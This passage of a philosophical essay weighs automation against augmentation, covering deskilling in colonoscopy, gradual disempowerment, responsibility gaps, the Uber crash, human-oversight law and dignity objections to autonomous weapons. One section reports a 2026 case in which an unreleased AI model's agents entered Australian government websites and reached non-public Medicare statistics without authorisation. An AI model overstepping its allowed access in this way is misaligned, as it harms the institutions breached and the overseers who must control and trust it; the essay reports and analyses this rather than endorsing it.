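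The question about automation is better evidence of what workers want, because they were told to assume that the AI could do the task. Their answers support the claim that people care who does their work, but workers don't all care about the same tasks. A designer who kept people involved in every task would disappoint many of them.

### The skill to act without the machine

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel through a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor directs the examination and decides what to do. This is augmentation, and it can work well. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

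In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of how doctors who were used to this help performed without it. They looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, comparing the three months before the centres introduced it with the three months after, when the doctors used it for some patients but not others. The detection rate in these colonoscopies fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 patients to 22.4 per cent of 648.

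The drop is large, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Critics also pointed out that total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload may explain the drop. Under Sánchez's grading, a before-and-after comparison like this one is a signal worth investigating rather than a demonstration.

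A larger trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026). Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
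|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found that these doctors did about as well afterwards as at the start, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly learned anything. The experienced doctors hardly changed.

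Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. That is plausible, but the Norwegian trial didn't test how doctors performed without AI during the period when they were using it, so it can't show that a loss occurred and then passed.

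The study also does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 23 per cent, a fall nearly as bad as the Polish result would be, to roughly 31 per cent, a rise. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Doctors also judged the size of polyps by eye, which is less reliable than counting laboratory-confirmed adenomas.

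AI might even improve training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on measures of quality, but the study included only six people.

For patients, some loss of skill could be worth accepting. Suppose AI raises detection by *a* percentage points when doctors use it, having used it lowers detection by *b* points when they don't, and they use it in a share *u* of examinations. Average detection rises when

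*ua* > (1 − *u*)*b*

which simplifies to *u* > *b*/(*a* + *b*). With the 14.4-point gain from the randomised trial and the 6-point Polish loss, the software is worth having if doctors use it in more than about 29 per cent of examinations. With a gain of 2 points, they would have to use it in more than 75 per cent. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing measurable, so for doctors like them any loss of skill would be too much.

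This calculation leaves out the doctor's dependence on the software. She may find more adenomas than ever with it and still be less able to work if the hospital cancels its subscription or moves her to a clinic that doesn't have it. Only some doctors will mind that.

Loss of skill doesn't always count in favour of augmentation. A passenger in a driverless car may forget how to drive, but nobody needs her to take over. A doctor with an AI assistant still has to catch what it misses, and the assistant may weaken the skill she needs to do that. Keeping a person in charge requires practice without the machine, which takes time and may mean worse results while people practise.

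### A population's influence

In the most ambitious argument about agency, Kulveit and colleagues (*Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025) argue that people throughout society could lose influence over the systems that govern their lives, even if no AI system turns against them. Economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who are unhappy can strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate. If AI takes over most of this work, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

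People can lose influence without any single decision being foolish. A firm replaces its clerks with software because software is cheaper, and a ministry does the same because software is faster. These changes can also reinforce each other. A firm with few workers could spend more of its profits lobbying for rules that suit it, and a government that gets most of its revenue from such firms would have less reason to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become an existential catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one economic route, in which AI displaces people from jobs until they can't afford what they need to survive.

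Brynjolfsson had a similar worry about bargaining power, but Kulveit and colleagues extend it beyond wages to culture and the state. They argue mainly from incentives, since no country has yet automated enough of its work to test their claim. The nearest evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Some political scientists think these governments answer less to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them, but others dispute that oil is the cause. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in the North Sea and has remained one.

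*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. The criticism has some merit, because AI companies need chip factories, electricity and investors who expect paying customers, and a society that has impoverished most of its members may not be able to provide them. But a collapse bad enough to stop AI would also be a disaster, so most of the worry remains even if the forecast changes.

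People can also have influence without being economically useful. Governments court pensioners, who can't threaten to strike, because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes count only because officials, judges and police officers carry out the results, and that these people can refuse orders to ignore an election. On that view, keeping people in the police and the courts matters much more than having them write a company's invoices. But augmentation doesn't guarantee that check on government either. If better tools let 1,000 police officers do the work of 10,000, a government needs the cooperation of far fewer people, even though a person still makes every arrest.

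### Choosing to hand over control

Friedman and Kahn treat the transfer of decisions as something a design does to people, but people also choose it. Someone who hires an accountant hasn't lost control of her money, and deciding what to delegate is itself an exercise of agency.

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google car that had no steering wheel or pedals. Toyota's "guardian angel" would not have helped him because it needs a driver. Markoff described Google's car as replacing human agency with a machine, and that may be fair for a commuter who used to drive. But Mahan had no control over steering to give up, and he gained the ability to travel without asking anyone for a lift. He still depended on a company to decide where its cars would go, as bus passengers do.

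What counts as a gain also depends on the setting. Delft Design for Values' *Design for Human Autonomy* (2025) points out that people move between roles as drivers, employees, patients and customers, and negotiate how much they control in each, so designers can't assume one idea of self-direction fits every role. Mahan might want a car that drives itself but still want to make his own medical decisions.

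Refusing to automate can also be paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for her own good. If a company made a clerk type invoices by hand to preserve her skills, although she wanted to automate the task, it would be treating her like a child. The case is different when the skill protects other people. An airline makes its pilots practise flying by hand mainly to protect passengers, so a pilot who would rather not practise has a weak complaint.

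The argument from delegation applies only to people who delegate their own decisions. When a hospital's managers give radiologists' work to software, the managers exercise their agency, but the radiologists may have had no say. The officials whose discretion moved to computer experts may also have had no say.

### Informed, endorsed and reversible

Mahan's ride suggests that handing a decision to a machine is acceptable if the person knows what she is giving up, endorses giving it up and can take the decision back. A programmer who lets an agent choose which files to edit, and can switch that setting off, also meets these conditions.

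A reasonable standard for informed consent is that people should know which decisions the machine makes and how it tends to go wrong. They don't need to understand the whole machine, just as passengers don't need to understand the whole aeroplane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses American judges who used risk scores in sentencing and parole without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because its maker kept the method secret. A judge in that position can't tell how much weight a score deserves. Asking for consent at every step creates a different problem. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a web browser that asks about each cookie, which respects informed consent but is such a nuisance that it's largely unusable.

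Endorsement is harder to judge when delegation has changed the person. A driver who has followed a navigation app for ten years may prefer it because she can no longer find her way without it. Asking whether she would have agreed at the start, had she known this would happen, may not settle the question, because people sometimes discover that they are glad to be rid of a skill.

The problem is worse if the machine influences her goals as well as her methods. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) argued that evidence should play a significant part in judging computers as decision makers. Evidence could show that an AI adviser finds better ways than she does to reach her existing goals. But if the adviser has also spent years steering her towards new goals, her approval of the results is much weaker evidence that its advice is good.

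Requiring reversibility rules out some good arrangements. A woman in the early stages of dementia might ask her bank to block large transfers from her account and to ignore any later request from her to lift the block. She wants the block to be irreversible because she doesn't trust her future judgement. A heavy drinker might install an alcohol lock, which won't let his car start until the driver passes a breath test. The lock would be useless if he could switch it off when drunk. The rule needs an exception for people who have a good reason to limit their own future choices.

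More seriously, the rule considers only the person who delegates. An official may understand a system for handling benefits claims, welcome it and be free to stop using it, but the claimants haven't agreed to anything. People affected by such decisions need a way to object, or at least a legitimate public procedure must have approved the system.

The rule can also fail when everybody follows it. Suppose 200 hospitals each employ five radiologists, and each lets four go after buying software that works well. Any one hospital could reverse its decision by hiring four of the many radiologists looking for work. But if a fault turns up in the software and all 200 hospitals want to reverse, they need 800. If half of those who left come back and the country now trains 50 new radiologists a year, filling the other 400 posts will take eight years. No hospital had a reason to pay for training radiologists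 it didn't plan to employ. To keep the choice reversible for all of them, a health authority would have to fund that training while the software still seemed to make it unnecessary.

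## Who answers for what the system does

Suppose the fault in the 200 hospitals' radiology software made it miss hundreds of tumours before anyone noticed. The patients' families would want to know who was to blame. But the managers bought a product that had passed its tests, the engineers trained it carefully, and blaming the software would be pointless. Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when a machine's decision causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed for it. If autonomous systems create such gaps and augmenting ones don't, that would support the part of premise 3 about responsibility.

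### How a gap could arise

Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*. He began with the rule people already use for machines. An operator who follows the manual is responsible for what the machine does, unless it behaves in ways the manual doesn't describe, in which case its maker is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, he can blame the manufacturer. The rule seems fair because the operator knows from the manual what to expect, which gives her control.

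That stops working when a machine goes on learning after its maker has sold it. Matthias gave the example of office-tower lifts that learn by trial and error where people are likely to be waiting. One day they strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lifts to do that, and the maker couldn't have predicted it, because they had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. It wasn't exactly a defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. The stakes are higher in another of his examples, a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child.

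His argument has three premises:

- A person is responsible for a harm only if she had control over what happened and knew the relevant facts.
- When a learning system does harm, its operator and its maker may both have lacked that control and knowledge.
- The machine can't be responsible either.

If all three are true, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that machines do.

Matthias says little in defence of the last premise, but Sparrow argues for it at length in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a person did this, it would be a war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. Sparrow thinks that once the aircraft makes its own choices, blaming the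 programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. He also thinks it unfair to blame the officer who sent the aircraft if it was really choosing its own targets.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold someone responsible only if we can at least imagine punishing them, and that punishment has to make them suffer. We could damage a robot or dock its pay, but the victims' relatives would hardly accept this as punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to pity. Sending such a robot to war would defeat the purpose of using machines, because we would have to mourn it as we mourn soldiers.

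He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to bear the blame. He argues that in a just war somebody must be able to answer for each death, partly because we owe our enemies that much respect, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

### What the critics reject

Some critics deny that the people involved lack control. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a military commander can leave an autonomous weapon in its hangar, so she controls whether it harms anyone, even if she can't control whom it harms.

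They may not lack foresight either. Suppose a haulage company runs 1,000 driverless lorries, each covering 100,000 miles a year, and the fleet has one serious crash every 10 million miles. The company doesn't know where or when the next crash will happen, but it knows to expect about ten a year. Matthias dismissed this statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee against errors, but he seems to have dismissed it too quickly. A man who speeds through a village doesn't know whom he will hit, if anyone, but we still blame him if he hits somebody.

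*What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) argues that if an autonomous weapon isn't a moral agent, there are two possibilities when it causes harm. If somebody involved knew or should have known of the danger and could have acted differently, that person is responsible. Otherwise the harm was a genuine accident, and nobody is responsible for it, just as nobody is responsible for a lightning strike.

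Peter Königs accepts that gaps can exist but doubts that they matter. *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (Champagne 2025) argues that this position is incoherent, since a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that troubles nobody. This is mostly an argument about words, and it can't show whether a gap is bad enough to justify keeping a machine out of use. Champagne's argument about deterrence is better. People take care partly because others will blame them if they don't, and a maker who can point to the machine's autonomy has less blame to fear. Königs replies that careless makers are still blameworthy. Champagne doubts that anyone could prove carelessness without a link between the maker's conduct and the particular thing the machine did.

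Whether autonomous systems create gaps in responsibility depends on what "autonomous" means. Champagne thinks that gaps arise only with autonomy that resembles free will, and that nobody has yet built a robot with it. Sparrow allows that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, the officer who uses it is responsible, just as she would be for artillery shells that land off target. For the systems that companies sell today, the argument therefore seems to show only that some harms are accidents, as some were before computers existed.

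Automation could still make blameless harms more common. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same distance as the driverless lorries, and somebody would have been at fault in 15 of them. The lorries have ten, and somebody is at fault in two. The number of crashes has halved, but the number with nobody to blame has risen from five to eight. Most people would probably still prefer the lorries, but those who think victims deserve to have someone held to account would be accepting a real loss in exchange for ten fewer crashes.

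Other critics, such as Tigard (2020) in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argue that our practice of holding one another responsible is flexible enough to include machines. Engineers already investigate a faulty system, correct it and withdraw it if it can't be trusted, which resembles some of what we do with people. But this doesn't answer Sparrow's question about the grieving relatives, most of whom would not regard retraining the system as a substitute for blame.

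### Answering without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects the premise that responsibility requires control and knowledge. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to say that this was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to ask what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed. On Kiener's account, a person who caused a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind must answer for it, even if she did nothing wrong.

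On Kiener's view, when an autonomous vehicle crashes, too many people are responsible rather than too few. In one example, Carol has written software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up and skids. Neither decision alone would have caused the crash, and neither person was careless, but Kiener thinks both must answer for it, along with the testers, regulators and designers who contributed.

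Kiener changes the subject slightly, because owing an explanation is different from deserving blame. But Matthias had said that being responsible can mean either one, so Kiener closes at least half of the gap. He acknowledges that his solution has a practical weakness, because if 50 people owe the family an explanation, each can send them to somebody else.

A simpler solution is for one person or company to accept responsibility beforehand. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of high enough standing agrees to answer for whatever the machine does. This too rejects the premise about control, because that person is responsible for having accepted the role, whether or not they could control the machine. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive made a commercial version of this promise, saying the company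 would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself.

Accepting liability gives a company a reason to be careful. If each of the haulage company's ten yearly crashes costs it $2 million in compensation, it pays $20 million a year, or $20,000 a lorry. A better sensor that halves the crashes saves $10,000 a lorry each year, so the company will buy it if it costs less than that, even if nobody could have proved negligence in court. Legislators can also impose liability on companies that don't accept it voluntarily. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that treat software as a product, which makes its manufacturer liable for harm caused by defects even if nobody proves fault.

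Compensation doesn't do everything that blame does. A rich company may treat it as a running cost, and a small one may go bankrupt before it pays. A general who accepts responsibility for killings by a robot may satisfy the rules of war, but if she couldn't have prevented them, punishing her would be the injustice that worried Sparrow.

### The person nearest the machine

If responsibility requires control and knowledge, keeping a person in charge of an augmenting system isn't enough to make her responsible for what it does. Sparrow made this point about fighter pilots. If a computer identifies the aircraft on a pilot's screen as friends or enemies, and he has seconds to decide, he chooses whether to fire but depends on the computer for the most important fact, which is whether the aircraft is an enemy.

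The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame the human operators of automated systems for failures they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which many people blamed the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a control room light that showed only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close.

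On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 miles an hour. An alert driver who braked hard could have stopped it in about 60 metres.

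The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept recalculating where she was going. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but waited one second before acting, because Uber had built in a delay to avoid braking for false alarms. It sounded a warning to Vasquez with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had also arranged for the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be disabled whenever its own system was driving.

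The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It said an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention, as people watching a reliable machine generally do. The company had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The investigators also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of the tests.

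The legal consequences were much less evenly spread. Uber reached a private settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez, the only person prosecutors charged, was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

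Elish's idea fits this case only in part. Vasquez had a brake pedal, a clear duty and probably enough time, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But Uber had designed the car to rely on her in the final seconds without alerting her that she had to act. Uber also chose how many people to put in the car and how closely to check on them. The case also counts against the idea that autonomy makes blame impossible to assign. Investigators easily found careless decisions by people at Uber, but only Vasquez was criminally charged.

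### Can the law rely on a human overseer?

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found two faults. People mostly can't do the review the policies require, because they follow bad advice from the software and often overrule good advice. The policies also make faulty systems look acceptable, since an agency can buy a doubtful program, assign an official to review its output and say that she makes the final decision.

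Suppose an official signs 10,000 benefit decisions a year. The software gets 200 of them wrong and she catches 20, so she signs 180 wrong decisions. The agency can tell each claimant that a person reviewed the case, and can blame her if a newspaper asks about the errors.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision at all, and give evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the agency expects of them. The public could then review and approve the plan. This would take time, and an agency might keep a worse manual process because it couldn't afford the studies. A weak reviewer may also be better than none for the 20 people whose cases she corrects. Green objects to counting reviewers as a safeguard before anyone has checked that they work, not to having them.

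Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its results, overrule it and stop it. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

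The EU had planned to apply these rules from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 requires more than a person who can stop the system, as Vasquez could. Its warning about relying too much on the machine shows that its drafters knew about the problem Green describes. But it doesn't specify how often an overseer must catch mistakes for oversight to count as effective, so an official who catches 20 of 200 mistakes might pass. Regulators could still set a tougher standard before the rules apply.

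### Meaningful human control

If a person's presence doesn't guarantee responsibility, we need some other test of whether people are really in control. Campaigners and diplomats discussing autonomous weapons had used the phrase "meaningful human control" for several years without agreeing on what it meant. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers of technology, proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It has two conditions:

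- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: what the system does can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do, and who accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

Neither condition requires anybody to approve each action, so an autonomous system can satisfy both. To pass the tracking condition, a driverless taxi must, for example, slow down when a ball rolls into the road, because a child may follow, and make way for an ambulance even if its passenger is late. Uber's test car failed this condition because it couldn't respond properly to a woman crossing where people weren't supposed to cross. For the taxi to pass the tracing condition, its company needs someone who knows how the cars tend to fail, decides where they may run and accepts the blame for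 bad decisions. A taxi that meets both conditions is under meaningful human control even with nobody in the driver's seat.

The partly secret risk scores that some American judges consult are an augmenting design. A judge can respond to a reason that the score leaves out, such as a defendant's sick mother, so the design may pass the tracking condition as long as she doesn't simply follow the score. The tracing condition is harder to pass, because the judge answers for the sentence without fully understanding the score, and the score's makers, who do understand it, know nothing about the defendant. The design could pass the tracing condition if the court could inspect the method and train its judges to use the score.

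Designs therefore differ in how they affect responsibility, as premise 3 claims, but the difference doesn't depend on Markoff's distinction between designing people in and designing them out. An augmenting system can leave a person to blame for things she can't control, and the owner of an autonomous system can know exactly what she is responsible for.

The definition has two problems. It requires systems to respond to the relevant reasons, but a passenger and a cyclist may disagree about how fast the taxi should go, and somebody has to decide whose reasons count for more. That is a value judgement, like the one the hospital had to make about missed diseases and false alarms. A company could also satisfy the tracing condition on paper but create another moral crumple zone, by training a junior safety officer and making her sign for the fleet without giving her the power to take it off the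 road.

### A company answers for its agent

In October 2026 OpenAI had to account in public for a breach that none of its staff had told a model to carry out. On 18 June one of its unreleased models had gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The company's agents had entered at least five Australian government websites, including Medicare's. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. OpenAI said the model had not reached any personal health records.

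Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opened his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October with an apology, after Sam Altman, who runs the company, had declined to appear. Kwon called the breach accidental but said OpenAI should have handled its responsibilities better, and he didn't use the agent's autonomy as an excuse. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he conceded that this response "was not good enough" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

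This is close to what Kiener thinks people owe after causing harm. Kwon acknowledged OpenAI's part in it, explained the company's conduct and said it would make changes, including notifying those affected immediately. The case for a responsibility gap is much weaker for the delay than for the breach. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have predicted what the agent would do on 18 June, although the company chose to run it with access to the outside world. But people at the company knew about the breach for weeks and decided to wait before reporting it.

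The hearing also showed a weakness in relying on companies to answer for their systems. Kwon agreed that the Australian authorities might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI hadn't told them. Kiener gives the people harmed a right to demand an explanation, but Medicare's staff didn't know about the breach for twelve weeks. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a law requiring companies to report such incidents. Information Age reported that OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and that the Australian government was still considering whether the Medicare breach had broken the law.

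## Dignity as a reason to keep people in control

OpenAI could meet most of the complaints it heard in Sydney by building agents that stay within their limits, and by telling people sooner when they don't. Many other objections to autonomous systems can also be met with practical changes. If a test car fails to recognise a pedestrian, engineers can improve its software, and if nobody will take responsibility for its crashes, legislators can make somebody liable. An objection from dignity, by contrast, is supposed to hold even if the machine never makes a mistake.

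Dignity here means a person's standing as someone others may not treat merely as an object or a data point. The idea comes largely from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people have a worth beyond any price and that nobody may use them merely as a means to an end.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has sorted objections to autonomous weapons into two kinds. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) explains that some depend on the limits of the technology and others don't. To tell which kind an objection is, one can imagine a perfect machine and ask whether the objection would still apply.

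In the screening hospital, *d* stood for the value of having a doctor decide. Suppose a doctor with the final say gets *e* decisions wrong each year that the software would have got right, and each does harm *h*. Keeping her in charge is right only if *d* > *e* × *h*. Better software doesn't reduce *d*, so it can't answer the objection, but it does mean that acting on the objection does more harm, because *e* grows as the software improves. Someone who thinks no amount of harm can outweigh dignity would keep the doctor whatever *e* was. Many people think that about killing, though hardly anybody thinks it about mammograms.

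### Weizenbaum and the machine therapist

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning what people typed back into questions. The program understood nothing, and Weizenbaum was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients by computer. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that we ought not to give computers certain tasks, however capable computers become. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) describes the book as being about the immorality of using computers for work that only people should do.

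Weizenbaum's argument applied even to intelligent computers. He wrote that he could see no limit, in principle, to the intelligence a computer might reach, but he thought this intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human matters, because a computer doesn't grow up among people as a child does.

Psychotherapy was Weizenbaum's (1976) main example in *A Response to John McCarthy*, which answered a draft review by McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory. He compared a computer's "cure" with prefrontal lobotomy, a brain operation that had relieved some mental disorders but done patients serious harm. He accepted that surgeons need some psychological distance to cut into a living body, but thought many of them ended up seeing everyone, themselves included, as objects. He argued that a patient must never be led to see *himself* that way, and feared that therapy by computer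 would necessarily have this effect.

This argument depends more on performance than it seems to, since a trial could test whether patients come to see themselves as objects. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) similarly preferred to say that lobotomy doesn't cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. By the same reasoning, a program that damaged a patient's view of himself would have failed to cure him. McCarthy supported no existing program and thought the work premature, but he wanted to debate whether it was immoral even to try, if researchers took the usual medical precautions in testing for benefits and side effects.

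Suppose such a trial found that patients thought no less of themselves after a year with a program than after a year with a human therapist. Weizenbaum could then have accepted the program or said that it was still wrong. Only the second answer is strictly an objection based on dignity, and he offered less in its defence. He predicted that machine therapy would spread an image of what it means to be human that would harm our culture too much, but that is also a claim about effects, though a much harder one to test.

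The second answer is defensible, though. Most people would think less of a condolence letter, even a perfectly worded one, if they learned that software had written it, because they wanted somebody to have thought about their loss. A patient in distress might want the same from a therapist, and a program couldn't provide it by improving its wording.

In an early draft of the review, McCarthy (1976) also objected to Weizenbaum's apparent hostility to analysing living things as interacting parts. He wrote that anyone who took this literally would have to give up medicine, though he doubted that Weizenbaum meant it that way. He was more worried that Weizenbaum had called some research "obscene", including work on computer psychiatry. McCarthy asked how a poor graduate student in AI could be sure of not being guilty of obscenity, and he feared that such language would help people who wanted the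 power to approve or forbid research.

Calling something "obscene" expresses a reaction, but gives someone who doesn't share that reaction nothing to check. In *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, Lim (2019) similarly argues that merely asserting that such weapons threaten dignity begs the question. Those who make the dignity objection need to explain what a machine does to a person that a human doing the same job would not.

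### A weapon that can't recognise its victim

The American military defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Philosophers and lawyers have developed the dignity objection most fully for these weapons, where it must be weighed against the lives at stake.

Christof Heyns, a lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons even if the weapons obeyed the laws of war as well as soldiers do, or better. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) sets out his reasons. He thought that such a weapon reduces the person it targets to "an object that has to be destroyed", with no chance of appealing to her enemy's humanity. He also thought that the people on whose behalf the weapon kills lose the opportunity to make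 a moral decision. Heyns applied the argument to policing as well, and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) notes that some governments have since taken it up.

The philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion from the law. He argued that the rules of war, unlike the rules of chess, need somebody to interpret them. Under the ICRC's guidelines, for example, a civilian becomes a legitimate target only if her actions do enough harm, do it directly, and are meant to help one side against the other. Asaro inferred that the law already assumes human judgement, and he wanted it to state explicitly that nobody may take a life without an informed and considered human decision.

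Together these arguments come to something like this:

- Killing someone is compatible with her dignity only if whoever decides to kill her recognises that her life has value, and judges that there is good enough reason to end it.
- A machine cannot recognise the value of a life.
- Letting a machine decide to kill someone therefore violates her dignity, however accurate the machine is.

The second premise seems true of any weapon that armies have now. The first is harder to defend, because so much ordinary killing in war fails to meet it. A gunner who shells a wood ten miles away doesn't know who is in it, and a bomber crew at night recognises nobody. Sharkey thinks autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too. Since the concept is also ambiguous, she advises opponents of these weapons not to rely on it alone. Dieter Birnbacher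 also criticises resting the case on dignity. In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), he calls it an "integrative and open concept", and an open concept is hard to write into a ban.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that those who want a ban need a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always conflicts with human dignity. Failing to recognise the victim doesn't qualify, because shells don't recognise their victims either. Neither does the fact that nobody chose the particular victim, which is also true of landmines. Causing a cruel death doesn't qualify either. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* points out that imprecise weapons have left many soldiers to die slowly and in misery, and that a weapon that killed at once might even be an improvement.

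A supporter of the ban can reply that a wrong doesn't become acceptable by being common, and that if landmines share the fault, they are wrong too. This reply seems logically sound to me, but it turns the argument into a criticism of much of modern war, which few of the governments involved are prepared to accept.

Mercy may be the best candidate for what makes a human decision special. A soldier who may lawfully shoot can decide not to, and Leveringhaus (2022) treats replacing human agency with artificial agency as an objection in itself. But soldiers also kill out of fear and anger. Suppose that in one campaign soldiers take pity on 20 enemies they could lawfully have shot, but panic and kill 30 civilians whom a machine would have spared. Someone who still prefers the soldiers must think it is worse to be killed by a machine's decision than by a frightened soldier's, and the civilians'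 families may disagree.

Campaigners have a tactical reason to use the dignity argument anyway. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the successful campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs relied on the rule that weapons must distinguish civilians from combatants. An objection based on that rule would no longer apply to autonomous weapons that could tell the two apart, so Rosert and Sauer would put dignity first. The argument's usefulness to campaigners isn't evidence that it is sound. Sparrow had already argued that nobody could be held responsible for killings by autonomous weapons. In *Robots and respect*, he found the case that these weapons are evil in themselves weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but still strong enough to justify a ban.

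Governments haven't settled the question. In November 2026 the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons, without committing to make it legally binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the ICRC regretted this and wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. Engineers could avoid the first prohibition by making their weapons predictable, but no technical improvement would exempt a weapon that targets people from the second.

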